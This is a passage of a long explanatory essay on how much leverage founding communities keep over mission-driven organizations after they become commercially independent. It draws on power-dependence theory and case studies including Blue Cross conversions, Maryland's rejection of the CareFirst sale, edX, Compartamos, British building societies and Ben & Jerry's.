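# How Much Leverage Founding Communities Keep Over Mission-Driven Organizations After Commercial Independence

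## What is a founding community, and what gives it leverage?

A founding community is the group of people outside management who gave an organization its purpose or its first money, staff or users. Examples include the donors and volunteers behind a new charity, the programmers who write free software in their evenings, and the researchers whose shared worry leads a few of them to open a laboratory. In the early years, managers can hardly act against these people because managers have nobody else to turn to.

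Some of these organizations later reach commercial independence, the point at which they can get capital, staff and customers without their founding community. This usually happens gradually. A software company, for example, may stop needing volunteers years before it stops needing the goodwill of the engineers it hopes to hire. The question of what the community can still do after independence has come up at charities that became companies, ethical brands bought by multinationals, foundation-owned firms, open-source software projects, and most recently the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

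Leverage is the ability to make an organization decide differently than it otherwise would. A community has no leverage if managers consult it and then do what they had already planned. It also has no leverage if managers act on its beliefs only because they share them. The community gets what it wants, but it has no way to keep getting it if those managers change their minds or leave.

Founders should be considered separately from the rest of the community, because a founder with a majority of the votes can keep control for decades after the volunteers, donors and early users have lost all say. When such a founder defends the original cause, outsiders tend to credit the community with the founder's influence. Investors also sometimes push a founder out while the community keeps rights under a charter or license.

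### Why dependence creates power

The usual explanation of this kind of influence goes back to the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, who objected to the habit of describing people or groups as "powerful", as if power were a trait like height. Power belongs to a relation. A may have a great deal of it over B and none over C, and what A has over B comes from B's dependence. Emerson had that dependence rise with how much B wants something A controls, and fall with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting the cost of switching. In his notation:

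P(ab) = D(ba)

Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and he stressed the "could". He held that this power equals B's dependence on A. It becomes visible only when A asks for something B does not want to give, so a community that has never made an unwelcome demand has little idea how much leverage it holds.

Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. A third child then moves into the neighborhood and befriends one of them. Nothing has happened between the original pair, but the child with the new friend now needs the other less. Emerson expected that child to get its way more and more often, perhaps without either of them understanding why. Similarly, an organization's first outside investor makes it less dependent on its founding community.

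Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the idea to whole organizations, an approach called resource dependence theory. Ozan Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, break their account of dependence into how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and how few alternatives there are. Discretion is the easiest to overlook. Every organization needs electricity, as Jaquette points out, but the power company gains little control because it cannot simply refuse to sell it. Similarly, a donor has no more discretion over an unconditional gift once the organization has received it, so only the next gift can give the donor leverage.

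In a hypothetical example, a small charity has a budget of $2 million a year, and one donor gives half of it. Few other people fund this kind of work, so the director could replace only $200,000 of the donor's money within a year. Later the charity's work grows into a company with $4 billion in revenue, and the donor still gives $1 million.

| Invented figures, per year | Small charity | Large company |
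|---|---|---|
| Total income | $2 million | $4 billion |
| Donor supplies | $1 million | $1 million |
| Donor's share of income | 50% | 0.025% |
| Amount managers could replace | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Loss if the donor leaves | $800,000 | about zero |

Suppose the charity's director wants to sign a sponsorship deal worth $300,000, and the donor threatens to leave over it. Signing would lose $800,000 to gain $300,000, so the director drops the deal. The donor has leverage over that decision, but the director would still sign a deal worth $900,000. The large company takes in $1 million about every two hours and could borrow that amount from any bank. Even if it couldn't replace the donor's money, the threat could change only decisions worth less than $1 million, and the decisions that people fight over at a company of that size are worth hundreds of millions. The same donor making the same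 threat has less leverage there because the company has more alternatives and its decisions involve more money.

Share of income can also be a misleading measure of leverage. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describes Pfeffer and Salancik's notion of a critical resource, which may be a very small part of total costs but without which the organization cannot function. If the donor in the example also owned the company's name, or if the founding community included the twenty engineers who understood the company's oldest code, the 0.025% share would be a poor measure of leverage.

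Emerson argued that unequal relations tend to shift, and he derived four ways the weaker side can make them more equal. It can want less of what the stronger side provides, or find another source. It can make the stronger side want more of what it offers, often by giving status, which is easy to give. Or it can band together with others in the same position, so that the stronger side has no alternative. A young organization that starts selling a product to escape its donors is looking for another source, and it becomes commercially independent when it succeeds. The community is then the weaker side and has the same four options: lose interest, back a rival or an independent copy of the project (a fork), make its approval worth having, or act as a bloc.

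The weaker side can also respond by changing its values until giving way is no longer painful, which Emerson called cost reduction. On this account, managers who need an investor can sincerely come to believe that the mission requires what the investor wants, so the organization can shift without anyone lying.

Outsiders also exert power through appointments. In Pfeffer and Salancik's account, as Nienhüser relates it, whoever controls critical resources uses that control to influence the choice of top executives, who then make the decisions. Organizations also commonly give supporters a seat on the board, a bargain that Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describe as "trading sovereignty for support". A founding community may well get seats this way while the organization depends on its money, and later funders will get them the same way.

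Nienhüser judged the theory empirically well confirmed. Davis and Cobb were more careful, noting that the original tests compared industries rather than firms, and that a pattern among industries may not hold for the firms within them. For instance, the data seemed to show that competitors often shared directors, although American law had forbidden this since 1914. The industry categories were probably too broad, grouping paint makers with drug companies. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, examined Pfeffer's worry that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The early tests also dealt with mergers and boards of large firms, which are very different from volunteers and small donors. Emerson's basic point, that people who are easy to replace have little leverage, needs less proof than the theory's specific predictions about mergers.

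### Exit, voice and the rule of officials

Dependence explains why a community might have leverage. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman named the two main ways of using it, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands, a donor stops giving or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and pressing for change through complaint, argument or a vote. Hirschman originally treated exit as easy unless loyalty held a person back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he admitted that he had underrated voice, because the effort can become a benefit for people who find taking part rewarding. Founding communities have many such people, which may be why they keep writing open letters to organizations that no longer need them.

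Exit and voice both weaken with commercial independence, and they weaken each other. Leaving hurts an organization only if it cannot replace whoever left, and those who leave can no longer argue from inside. Emerson observed that the least dependent members of a group break away first, and that these tend to be the members the group values most. An engineer with five job offers resigns on principle, while a colleague with none stays and has less influence. Hirschman's scheme is easier to apply after the fact than to test. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, reviewed the research that followed and found the results somewhat disappointing, given how perceptive the original idea was.

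A community can also lose control without any outside money. Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an abridged English text from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, studied the German Social Democrats, the largest socialist party of the time and one he had belonged to. Early labor organizations controlled their leaders tightly. In one league of Italian farm workers, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and written authority signed by every member to open wage talks. Such controls work on a small scale. As an organization grows, the tasks become too technical for members to follow, salaried specialists take them over, and the members settle for summary reports. Michels thought that members' control weakens as the membership, the treasury and the party press grow, until it is "purely fictitious". He also observed local leaders nominating one another in turn as delegates to the party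 congress. From this he drew his "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that every organization ends up under the rule of a few.

Michels's conclusion rests too heavily on one party to be called a law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes his theory but still grants that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional officials. Even a tendency is enough to worry founding communities, which usually have less power than the Social Democrats' rank and file had. Those members had a formal right to remove their leaders, and their subscriptions sustained the party. Most founding communities have no vote, and after commercial independence the organization no longer depends on their money. Michels did suggest one remaining source of leverage, since he wrote that leaders give ground to discontented members mainly when a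 rival group of leaders is ready to use the discontent.

### Drift or adaptation

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's decisions away from its stated purpose. The term comes up most often in work on businesses with a social aim, and the standard example is microfinance, or small loans to poor people. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for such lending, accused several microfinance organizations of drifting toward profit. A typical sign of drift is a rise in average loan size, because larger loans go to better-off borrowers.

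*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) offers a general theory of drift but defines it differently, as a gap that outside audiences perceive between what an organization does and what they take it to be. These perceptions may not match the organization's decisions, since it may drift for years before anyone notices, or seem to be drifting when only its methods have changed.

The most useful proposition from Grimes and colleagues is that an organization is most likely to keep to its core work when its resources roughly match its needs. Managers then change only the edges. An organization with very little to spare does what its funders want, even if that alters its core. One with a great deal to spare also alters its core, because nothing forces it to be disciplined about new ventures. Their example is America Online, which used its record share price to buy Time Warner for $165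 billion. If the proposition is right, the risk to an organization's core falls and then rises again as it moves toward commercial independence. Grimes and colleagues argued this from earlier studies in a theory paper and did not test it.

They also objected that change can be adaptation rather than betrayal, which any community with a grievance should consider. Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, kept its business model and did not offer online DVD rental until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded. Grimes (2019), writing for investors, called the assumption that drift is always harmful lazy and often false. This is persuasive for a company whose purpose is to rent out films at a profit. It is less persuasive for an organization with a public purpose, because adaptation protects the organization, which can thrive while doing something its founding community never wanted.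 A charity's managers need to show that the change serves its purpose better, which is harder than showing that it kept the charity running.

*Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020) argued that most organizations have several missions, so the same decision can look faithful to one audience and like drift to another. Yunus objected to microfinance lenders that became for-profit companies, and the criticism receded once their defenders argued that only public capital could bring loans to enough poor people. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also suggested that groups with different values inside and around an organization serve as guardrails, because each stops the others from dominating. Grimes and colleagues answered in *Beyond hybridity* that all organizations have competing values, not only those with a social aim. If the guardrail argument holds, a founding community is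 worth keeping involved even when it is wrong about a particular decision.

### Legal protections and the AI communities

Leverage that comes from dependence shrinks as the organization grows, but leverage that comes from law need not, and several legal devices are designed to make it last. A nonprofit may earn a lot of money, but it has no owners and must use any surplus for its purpose rather than pay it out as profit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A special share has little or no claim on profit but gives its holder specific voting or veto rights, such as over a sale of the company. A mission guardian is a director or trustee who is not chosen by investors and has the power to put the mission above profit.

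A formal veto still depends on people's support. Emerson treated authority as power that a group grants to an office, within limits the group sets. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty agrees that deans may do this. If the dean orders the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty will side with the professor. Mission guardians likewise depend on staff and investors, and no charter can guarantee that those groups will support them when they use their power.

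The AI cases involve two overlapping communities, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that began around Oxford at the start of the 2010s. Its members use evidence and calculation to try to determine how to do the most good with their money and careers. Global poverty was an early focus, and many members later came to rank the dangers of advanced AI near the top of their priorities. The AI safety community is older and looser. It includes researchers, writers and funders who think that AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe if nobody learns to control them. Its early centers were online forums and small institutes in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. People from these communities supplied ideas, some early money and a number of early staff to OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees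 started in 2021. Neither community has formal members with voting rights or anyone who can speak for it. They were not the only founding communities, especially at OpenAI, where technology investors and academic machine-learning researchers mattered at least as much.

### Four tests of a preserved mission

Change alone doesn't show whether an organization has kept its mission. That judgment depends mostly on four questions.

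One test is whether a legally binding text, such as a charter, trust deed or license, still states the mission. A web page or a founder's letter does not count. This test is the easiest to check and to pass. Several banks at the center of the 2008 financial crisis had published mission statements about integrity and trust.

One test of a founding community's leverage is whether the organization has turned down revenue, a customer or a merger for the sake of the mission. This test follows from Emerson's point that power is visible only when it meets resistance. It also guards against a tactic in Nienhüser's account of resource dependence, where managers escape a demand by creating the illusion that they have already met it.

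An organization's surplus, the money left over after costs, can go to its original purpose, to shareholders, to staff, or back into growth. Growth is the hardest to classify because managers can always describe it as serving the mission later.

A founding community's leverage depends partly on whether anyone outside management can enforce the mission through a lawsuit, a vote, a veto or a credible threat to take the work elsewhere. An organization can make sacrifices for its mission even when no outsider can enforce it, but the community is then relying on managers to keep behaving well.

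Evidence on these questions is thin. Few organizations have moved from a founding community to full commercial independence and left public records. The famous cases are disproportionately failures, because conflicts attract journalists and courts, while a manager who quietly drops a plan after a warning from an old donor leaves no record. Nobody has run a controlled comparison, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Founders choose their own legal forms, so a foundation-owned firm may have stayed faithful to its mission because of the foundation, or because its founder was committed enough to give it to one. Measuring leverage also requires knowing what managers would have done otherwise, and the emails and minutes that would show this mostly become public through lawsuits.

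## What stays behind when a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company?

A conversion moves the business of a nonprofit, or of a mutual (a firm that belongs to its customers), into a company with investors. A common view is that conversions protect the money but give up control over the service. The first half of that view rests on the charitable-asset rule, which legally requires a charity's property to keep serving charitable purposes even if the charity sells its business. If a nonprofit hospital sells itself for $200 million, that money stays charitable, but the buyer decides how many nurses to employ. American health insurance is the best place to test this view because many nonprofit insurers tried to convert in the 1990s and 2000s, and some regulators published their reasons for agreeing or refusing.

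### How a conversion works

Strictly speaking, a charity cannot turn into a company. Darryll Jones, a law professor, explains in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that the trustees instead sell some or all of the charity's assets to a for-profit buyer. The proceeds carry the same charitable obligation as the assets did. Trustees have legal duties toward the assets but no right to profit from them. Jones regards taxpayers as the real owners, since tax exemptions and deductions helped pay for the assets.

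When a nonprofit's board decides to sell, someone has to estimate the value of a business that has no shares and has never been on the market. A hypothetical nonprofit health plan has net assets of $10 million (its cash and buildings minus its debts) and earns $8 million a year. If investors pay 15 times earnings for similar insurers, the plan is worth $120 million, and a buyer who wants full control might add another 25%, for a total of $150 million. Selling the plan for the value of its net assets would give that buyer $140 million that belonged to charity. Maryland's conversion law includes net assets, earnings, market value and a premium for control among the measures of value, and lets the regulator decide how to weigh them.

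The price is most likely to be wrong when insiders are on both sides of the deal. A manager who will own part of the company afterwards, or run it, gains from a low price, and a charity has no shareholders to object. Jones writes that trustees with a stake in the buyer must leave the negotiation to substitutes who have none, and that federal tax law penalizes insiders who get too good a deal. A fair price usually counts as evidence of a fair process, and a fair process as evidence of a fair price, but Jones mentions a Delaware case in which the court found that directors had failed in their duties even though shareholders received more than the market price.

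A state official then reviews the sale, usually the attorney general, or the insurance commissioner if the charity is an insurer. Donors, patients and volunteers generally cannot sue in American courts over a charity's decisions, so their leverage depends on an official who is willing to act for them. The official can refuse the sale or agree on conditions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed on conditions with OpenAI in 2025.

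A charity also needs a court's permission to use its old assets for a new purpose. The nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui explained in ProMarket in 2025 that, under a doctrine called cy pres, the original purpose must have become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must be reasonably close to it. A charity with a broad purpose such as "better health" passes easily, because a grant-making foundation can take over that purpose. But Chan Loui argued that if a charity's purpose is to control how a company behaves, no price can make up for losing that control.

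Finally, the proceeds go to a new or existing foundation, which gives the money away for purposes like those of the old charity.

### Who got the money from the health plans

The Blue Cross plans began in the Depression, when hospitals needed paying patients. A typical plan sold 21 days of hospital care for $0.50 to $2.00 a month, according to *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* (Lieber, 2017). Blue Shield plans did the same for doctors' bills. States freed the plans from some taxes and insurance rules, and in return the plans were supposed to cover people no other insurer would take. The founding community therefore consisted of hospitals, state legislators and subscribers. By the 1990s the larger plans could do without the hospitals and legislators, but they still needed subscribers, who had other insurers to choose from.

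A number of nonprofit health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide care through a fixed network of doctors for a regular fee, became for-profit companies earlier, in the 1980s. In California, the buyers often included the plans' own managers. Regulators had little experience valuing such businesses and tended to accept low figures. Several of these plans later had stock market values many times what the charities had received for them. The charitable-asset rule applied to these sales as it did to later ones, but it protects only the value calculated for the sale.

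Without a valuation, a state can be left with no claim when a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, reported that Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, and that Nevada's regulators, one of whom had worked for Blue Cross, did not value Nevada's plan before its assets left the state. When the Colorado plan later became for-profit, Nevada had no claim. It received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

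California did far better with its own Blue Cross plan, which had moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint. According to Consumer Reports (2013), the plan first proposed giving $100 million to a charitable foundation. The state's commissioner of corporations rejected this and hired independent consultants to value the company. *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) described a hearing at which community groups largely backed a new offer of a $2 billion foundation, which Blue Cross had made at the commissioner's urging. Blue Cross eventually gave all its assets, more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, to two foundations that opened in 1996, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

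Both foundations still exist. The California Endowment has more than $3 billion in assets and is the state's largest private health foundation. Most foundations of this kind are much smaller. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Health-Conversion Funds Hold $16-Billion in Assets* reported median assets of $60.5 million, and the smallest foundation had $2.3 million.

So the money stays in charitable use after a conversion only if an official who can block the conversion insists on a proper valuation. The California foundations have paid for much health work, and $3.2 billion is more than any community group could have hoped to raise. But the foundations have no say in what WellPoint charges or whom it insures.

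### Maryland says no

In November 2001 WellPoint agreed to buy CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross and Blue Shield company for Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C. area. It offered $1.3 billion, with at least $450 million in cash and the rest in WellPoint shares. Maryland's legislature then insisted on cash only, and WellPoint later raised the price to $1.37 billion. Steven Larsen, the state's insurance commissioner, reviewed the deal for more than a year, with over 100 hours of testimony and ten expert reports, and rejected it in March 2003. The Maryland Insurance Administration's report on his decision (2003) is probably the most detailed public record of how a nonprofit's board came to give up its nonprofit status.

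Maryland law allowed a conversion only if the public received fair value and no executive received anything for the sale except pay for continued work. Larsen found that the deal failed both tests. His valuers at the investment firm Blackstone put the company at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, and he treated this range as a minimum. Such valuations fluctuate a lot, though. Similar Blue Cross companies fell from 17.1 times expected earnings in August 2002 to 13.3 times by February 2003. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Study of CareFirst and the Laws Affecting Nonprofit Health Service Plans* (2003) still cited estimates of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. If price had been the only problem, WellPoint could have reached the bottom of Larsen's range by adding $80 million.

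The way CareFirst had arrived at the price was harder to fix. Its board never obtained a valuation before the bidding. The investment bankers who ran the sale also advised the board on whether the price was fair, and most of their $13 million fee depended on the answer. The two bidders were WellPoint and Trigon, a Virginia insurer. CareFirst let Trigon know that seats on the merged company's board mattered a great deal, so Trigon offered five seats and less money than it was prepared to pay, and nobody asked it to raise its bid. WellPoint first bid less than Trigon, then matched it after some guidance. Larsen concluded that the auction seemed designed to end in a tie, which left the choice to depend on other factors, including the chief executive's future role and the executives' bonuses.

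Lieber puts the payments due to executives under the proposal at $120 million. The bonuses caused an outcry when they became public in March 2002, and the legislature banned such payments. WellPoint and the executives then replaced them with "retention bonuses" for staying two years, equal to the severance pay the executives had given up. Executives whom WellPoint dismissed without cause would still get the bonus. Larsen ruled that this was not pay for work.

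CareFirst's charter committed it to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". The advocacy group Community Catalyst, in *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), noted that Larsen's staff reviewed more than 10,000 pages of board papers and found no sign that the directors had ever discussed their duty to that mission. The directors did discuss capital, and CareFirst's advisers told them that the company could not raise enough money as a nonprofit. Blackstone found that the company could cover its spending needs, and the economist Beaulieu (2004), in *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions*, traced the supposed shortage mostly to a plan to buy other insurers. Beaulieu did this work for an advocacy group taking part in the Washington proceedings, but Larsen's consultants independently reached much the same view.

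CareFirst had a better argument for the sale than the bonuses might suggest. William Jews, the chief executive, told the regulators that Blue Cross plans stopped being insurers of last resort in the 1960s, when the federal government created Medicare for the old and disabled and Medicaid for the poor. Commercial insurers then offered cheaper cover to healthy groups, and a plan that kept charging everyone the same would have lost its healthy customers. CareFirst had already withdrawn from Medicaid, some Medicare programs and a state program for people with high medical costs. Beaulieu took the argument seriously. If a nonprofit insurer already behaves like a for-profit company, the public loses little by selling it and may gain a foundation that does the original job better. The alternative is to reform the insurer, and it's not obvious which costs less.

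This weakens the second half of the common verdict. By 2001 the people CareFirst was meant to serve had lost most of their control over it, even though its legal form had not changed. They could still appeal to an official with a veto, and they did. Hundreds of people came to Larsen's hearings, and ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003) credited consumer groups with winning him over on the price.

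After WellPoint gave up in April 2003, Maryland passed a law in May that wrote CareFirst's mission into statute, called for the replacement of twelve directors and banned a conversion for five years. The national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association objected that this amounted to state control and said CareFirst could no longer use the Blue Cross name. For an insurer, that name is the sort of critical resource Pfeffer and Salancik had in mind. A settlement followed two weeks later, according to a July 2003 report by the Maryland Insurance Administration. CareFirst kept the name, and the state gave up its right to approve executive pay guidelines and accepted a slower change of directors. The state kept the mission clause and the five-year ban.

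### What happened to premiums and patients

Elsewhere the conversions went ahead, so it is possible to measure what subscribers lost. Dafny (2019), *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, uses data on the health plans that employers bought between 1997 and 2009 to study Blue Cross conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. It compares premium changes in these markets with those over the same years in markets without a conversion, adjusting for local medical costs and unemployment. It also separates markets where the converting plan had a large market share from those where its share was small. An earlier version, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For- vs. not-for-profit insurers*, set the cutoff at about 20%.

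Where the converted plan had been large, premiums for fully insured employers (those whose insurer bears the risk of high claims) rose by about 18 points on an index that averaged 190, or between 9% and 10%. Where it had been small, Dafny found no significant change. The increase grew from about 4 points in the year of conversion to about 23 points three or more years later, with no clear upward trend beforehand. The estimate stays between 16 and 20 points when any one state is left out. Rivals also raised their prices by about 20 points. Employers who pay their own claims and hire an insurer for the paperwork saw little change. Dafny found no sign that quality improved, so better service is unlikely to explain the higher prices.

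Several of the converting plans were already mutuals by then, however, so the study is not quite a test of the charitable form. When Dafny's appendix splits the conversions, the increase appears among former mutuals, at about 12 points, while the estimate for former nonprofits is a 14-point fall with a margin of error that includes zero. The appendix doesn't split the nonprofits by market share, so they may simply have had smaller shares. Across all markets, conversions had no significant effect on average premiums.

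Lieber used national survey data from 1987 to 2008 to test whether fewer people had insurance after a conversion, comparing states where a plan converted with states where none did. Five years after a conversion, the share of people with insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, which cut the number of uninsured people by 9%. States where a plan tried to convert and failed had no such increase, so the increase probably did not occur because plans chose to convert where business was about to improve anyway.

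The increase in coverage came entirely from people in good health without disabilities, and entirely from states that let insurers charge sick people more. Lieber concluded that the plans had probably covered riskier customers as nonprofits than they did after converting. If the mission was to insure as many people as possible, the conversions helped. But the plans got their tax breaks for covering people other insurers refused, and by that measure the conversions did harm, or at least no good.

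Mark Hall and Christopher Conover studied conversions in California, Georgia, Missouri and Virginia for the state of North Carolina and found no major harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*. They warned that conversions could still do harm, because a for-profit plan has more reason to raise prices wherever it has the power to. Beaulieu similarly argued that a new owner will change what an insurer does only if regulation and competition leave room for the change and the change raises profits. This fits Dafny's finding that prices rose only where the plan was big enough to set them.

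Hospitals fit the pattern too. Medicare, the largest customer of most American hospitals, sets its own prices, so a new owner has less room to raise them and more reason to cut costs. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) found that in the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, profits rose, staffing fell and more patients died, but the damage to quality was much smaller after that. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved more at the converted hospitals, but changes in death rates and in the share of poor patients were similar in both groups. The later study is larger and uses matched hospitals, so it deserves more weight for today's hospitals, though the early rise in deaths is worrying because patients can't easily see it. A review from 2000 that Lieber cites concluded that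 nonprofit and for-profit hospitals behave quite similarly. If that is right, a community that gives up a nonprofit hospital loses less than it fears, mostly because the hospital was already behaving much like a for-profit one.

### edX: the money without the platform

Harvard and MIT started edX in 2012 as a nonprofit that offered university courses online to anyone, and committed $60 million to it. By 2021 it had tens of millions of users and commercial rivals with far more capital. That year the universities sold the website, the brand and the business for $800 million in cash to 2U, a company that ran online degrees for universities. 2U promised to keep a free way to take the courses. Some professors objected that they had made their courses for a nonprofit controlled by universities, and that nobody had asked them about a sale.

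Financially, the sale of edX to 2U was about as good as a conversion gets. The nonprofit received the $800 million, kept the open-source software that runs the site, and now gives grants under the name Axim Collaborative. It has no say over the edX website. In July 2024, 2U filed for bankruptcy with heavy debts, partly from the purchase, and its lenders took it over. The site kept running under owners that neither Harvard nor MIT had chosen.

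Payment in cash turned out to matter more than any other term in the contract. If the universities had accepted 2U shares, the nonprofit would have lost both the platform and nearly all the money. WellPoint had wanted to pay for CareFirst mostly in shares, but Maryland's legislature refused. MIT also used the software to set up its own course site, so it could offer the service again, though without the audience it had sold.

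### Compartamos: the nonprofits stay in charge

Nonprofits kept large stakes in the Mexican lender Compartamos after it became a company. Compartamos began in 1990 as a charity that made small loans to poor women, mostly in groups. Grants of a few million dollars paid for its early growth, and in 2000 its founders moved the lending into a company so that it could borrow and attract investors. By 2007 the original charity owned about 39% of the company, the American nonprofit Accion about 18%, and the World Bank's private-sector arm about 11%, which together made a majority. Managers, directors and other private investors owned the rest.

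In April 2007 these shareholders sold 30% of the company on the stock market for more than $450 million, all of which went to them rather than to the bank. The sale valued the whole company at over $1.5 billion. The shareholders had put in about $6 million in 2000. Borrowers were paying about 86% a year in interest before tax and more than 100% with tax. Richard Rosenberg, who analyzed the sale in 2007 for CGAP, a research group on financial services for the poor, calculated that nearly a quarter of the interest borrowers paid became profit, and that the bank's return on its shareholders' money was more than three times that of ordinary Mexican banks.

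Muhammad Yunus said that Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender that microcredit was supposed to replace. The bank's founders replied that high profits had let it grow from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 at the end of 2006, and that its success would attract more private money to microcredit. In their defense, about two-thirds of the proceeds went to owners with a public purpose, who could spend the money on helping the poor. Rosenberg worried that the borrowers had paid for all this, and that the nonprofit shareholders had left interest rates high although they had the votes to lower them.

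A later experiment suggests that Compartamos could have charged less without slowing its growth. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with the bank to vary its interest rates at random across 80 regions of Mexico for 29 months. Where rates were lower, people borrowed so much more that the bank's profits were about the same. However, the experiment came after the share sale, when the bank was much larger and had more competition. Lenders in Bolivia with similar nonprofit parents were already charging far less by 2007, in a more crowded market.

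Compartamos doesn't fit well with the claim that founders lose control when a nonprofit converts. The founding charity kept its votes and many of its original people. But as a shareholder it gained whenever profit rose, and so did the managers alongside it. Borrowers, who had no shares, would have gained from a lower interest rate.

### The building societies: members vote themselves out

British building societies were mutuals that lent savers' money to home buyers, and both savers and borrowers were members with a vote. The societies had built up large reserves over a century or more, which no living member had paid for. The charitable-asset rule did not cover these reserves because they belonged to the members. A 1986 law let members turn a society into a bank if three-quarters of the savers who voted and half of the borrowers who voted agreed.

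Abbey National converted in 1989, and most of the other large building societies followed in the late 1990s. Members received free shares or cash for their votes. When the Halifax, the largest society, converted in 1997, more than seven million people got shares, typically worth over £1,000 each. Speculators known as carpetbaggers opened accounts at the remaining societies, hoping for similar payouts. Members had the formal power to block the conversions, which almost none of the communities in the American cases had, but they usually approved them by huge majorities. Most had never used their vote, and the payment was worth more to them.

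None of the ten societies that converted or sold themselves to a bank was still independent by early 2009. Larger banks bought most of them. Northern Rock had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets, whereas a building society must raise at least half its funds from its members. In 2007 those markets stopped lending, savers queued outside its branches, and the government nationalized the bank the following year. It nationalized Bradford & Bingley a few months later. Lloyds rescued the Halifax, by then part of a larger group called HBOS. Some mutuals also got into trouble, and the Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009. But the largest failures were among the converted societies, and Northern Rock failed in large part because conversion had given it more freedom to borrow.

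Northern Rock also set up a charitable foundation for the north-east of England when it converted. The foundation received about 5% of the bank's profits every year and gave away some £200 million, but its income depended on the bank, and it closed some years after the bank failed.

Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, voted on conversion in 1998, and the members who wanted to stay mutual won by only about 34,000 votes out of more than two million. By then the society had started requiring new members to sign over any future conversion payment to charity. Each year fewer members stood to gain from converting, and the society has not held another vote. In 2024 Nationwide bought Virgin Money, the bank that had taken over Northern Rock's remaining branches.

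## Do mission promises written into a sale hold?

When Harvard and MIT sold edX, 2U promised to keep a free way to take the courses, but the universities kept no power to step in if a later owner dropped it. Most sellers who care about a mission end up in that position, because a buyer who pays for a whole company expects to run all of it. The owners of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got a better deal in 2000, when Unilever bought all their shares but agreed to leave some decisions to a board whose majority it could not appoint.

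Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in 1978. In 1984 they raised $750,000 for a new factory by selling shares only to Vermont residents. They paid decent wages and campaigned against rBGH, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. The founding community was a mix of customers, local shareholders and activists who shared the founders' politics. Cohen and Greenfield kept control through shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had dropped nearly 50% from its peak, and larger companies became interested in buying the company.

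The directors could probably have refused to sell. Vermont had amended its company law in 1998 to let directors of listed companies weigh the interests of the community and the benefits of staying independent, so the popular account that the law forced them to sell to the highest bidder is doubtful. They sold, but bargained hard over the terms.

### Who decided what

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, give a detailed account of those terms. Both are legal scholars at Harvard, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the later disputes. The agreements divided the company's decisions roughly like this:

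| Decision | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members in good faith |
| Budgets, factories, contracts, staff | The chief executive |
| Protecting the "historical social mission" | The board, working with the chief executive |
| Licensing and other uses of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block a use that damaged the brand's integrity |
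| Charitable giving | The board, with payments guaranteed for at least ten years |
| Anything not listed | Unilever |

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and their successors. Unilever promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. This made them mission guardians who did not depend on the company's owner for their seats.

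The board had no staff, however. Everyone at Ben & Jerry's, including the people who ran the website, answered to a chief executive Unilever had chosen. Many decisions also involved both operations and the social mission. Closing a factory is an operational matter, but it can badly hurt a town that the social mission was supposed to help.

The board also did not formally represent the founding community. The first independent directors had sat on the board before the sale, but their successors needed only the votes of the other independent directors. The Vermont shareholders had sold their shares, and customers had no vote.

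The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke its promises. But Unilever now owned Ben & Jerry's, so it was unclear who could sue Unilever in the company's name, and nobody had to settle that question for two decades.

### Twenty quiet years

From 2000 to 2020 the directors and Unilever settled their arguments in private. The board approved political messages on social media and ice cream flavors for progressive causes. These cost Unilever little and probably helped sell ice cream.

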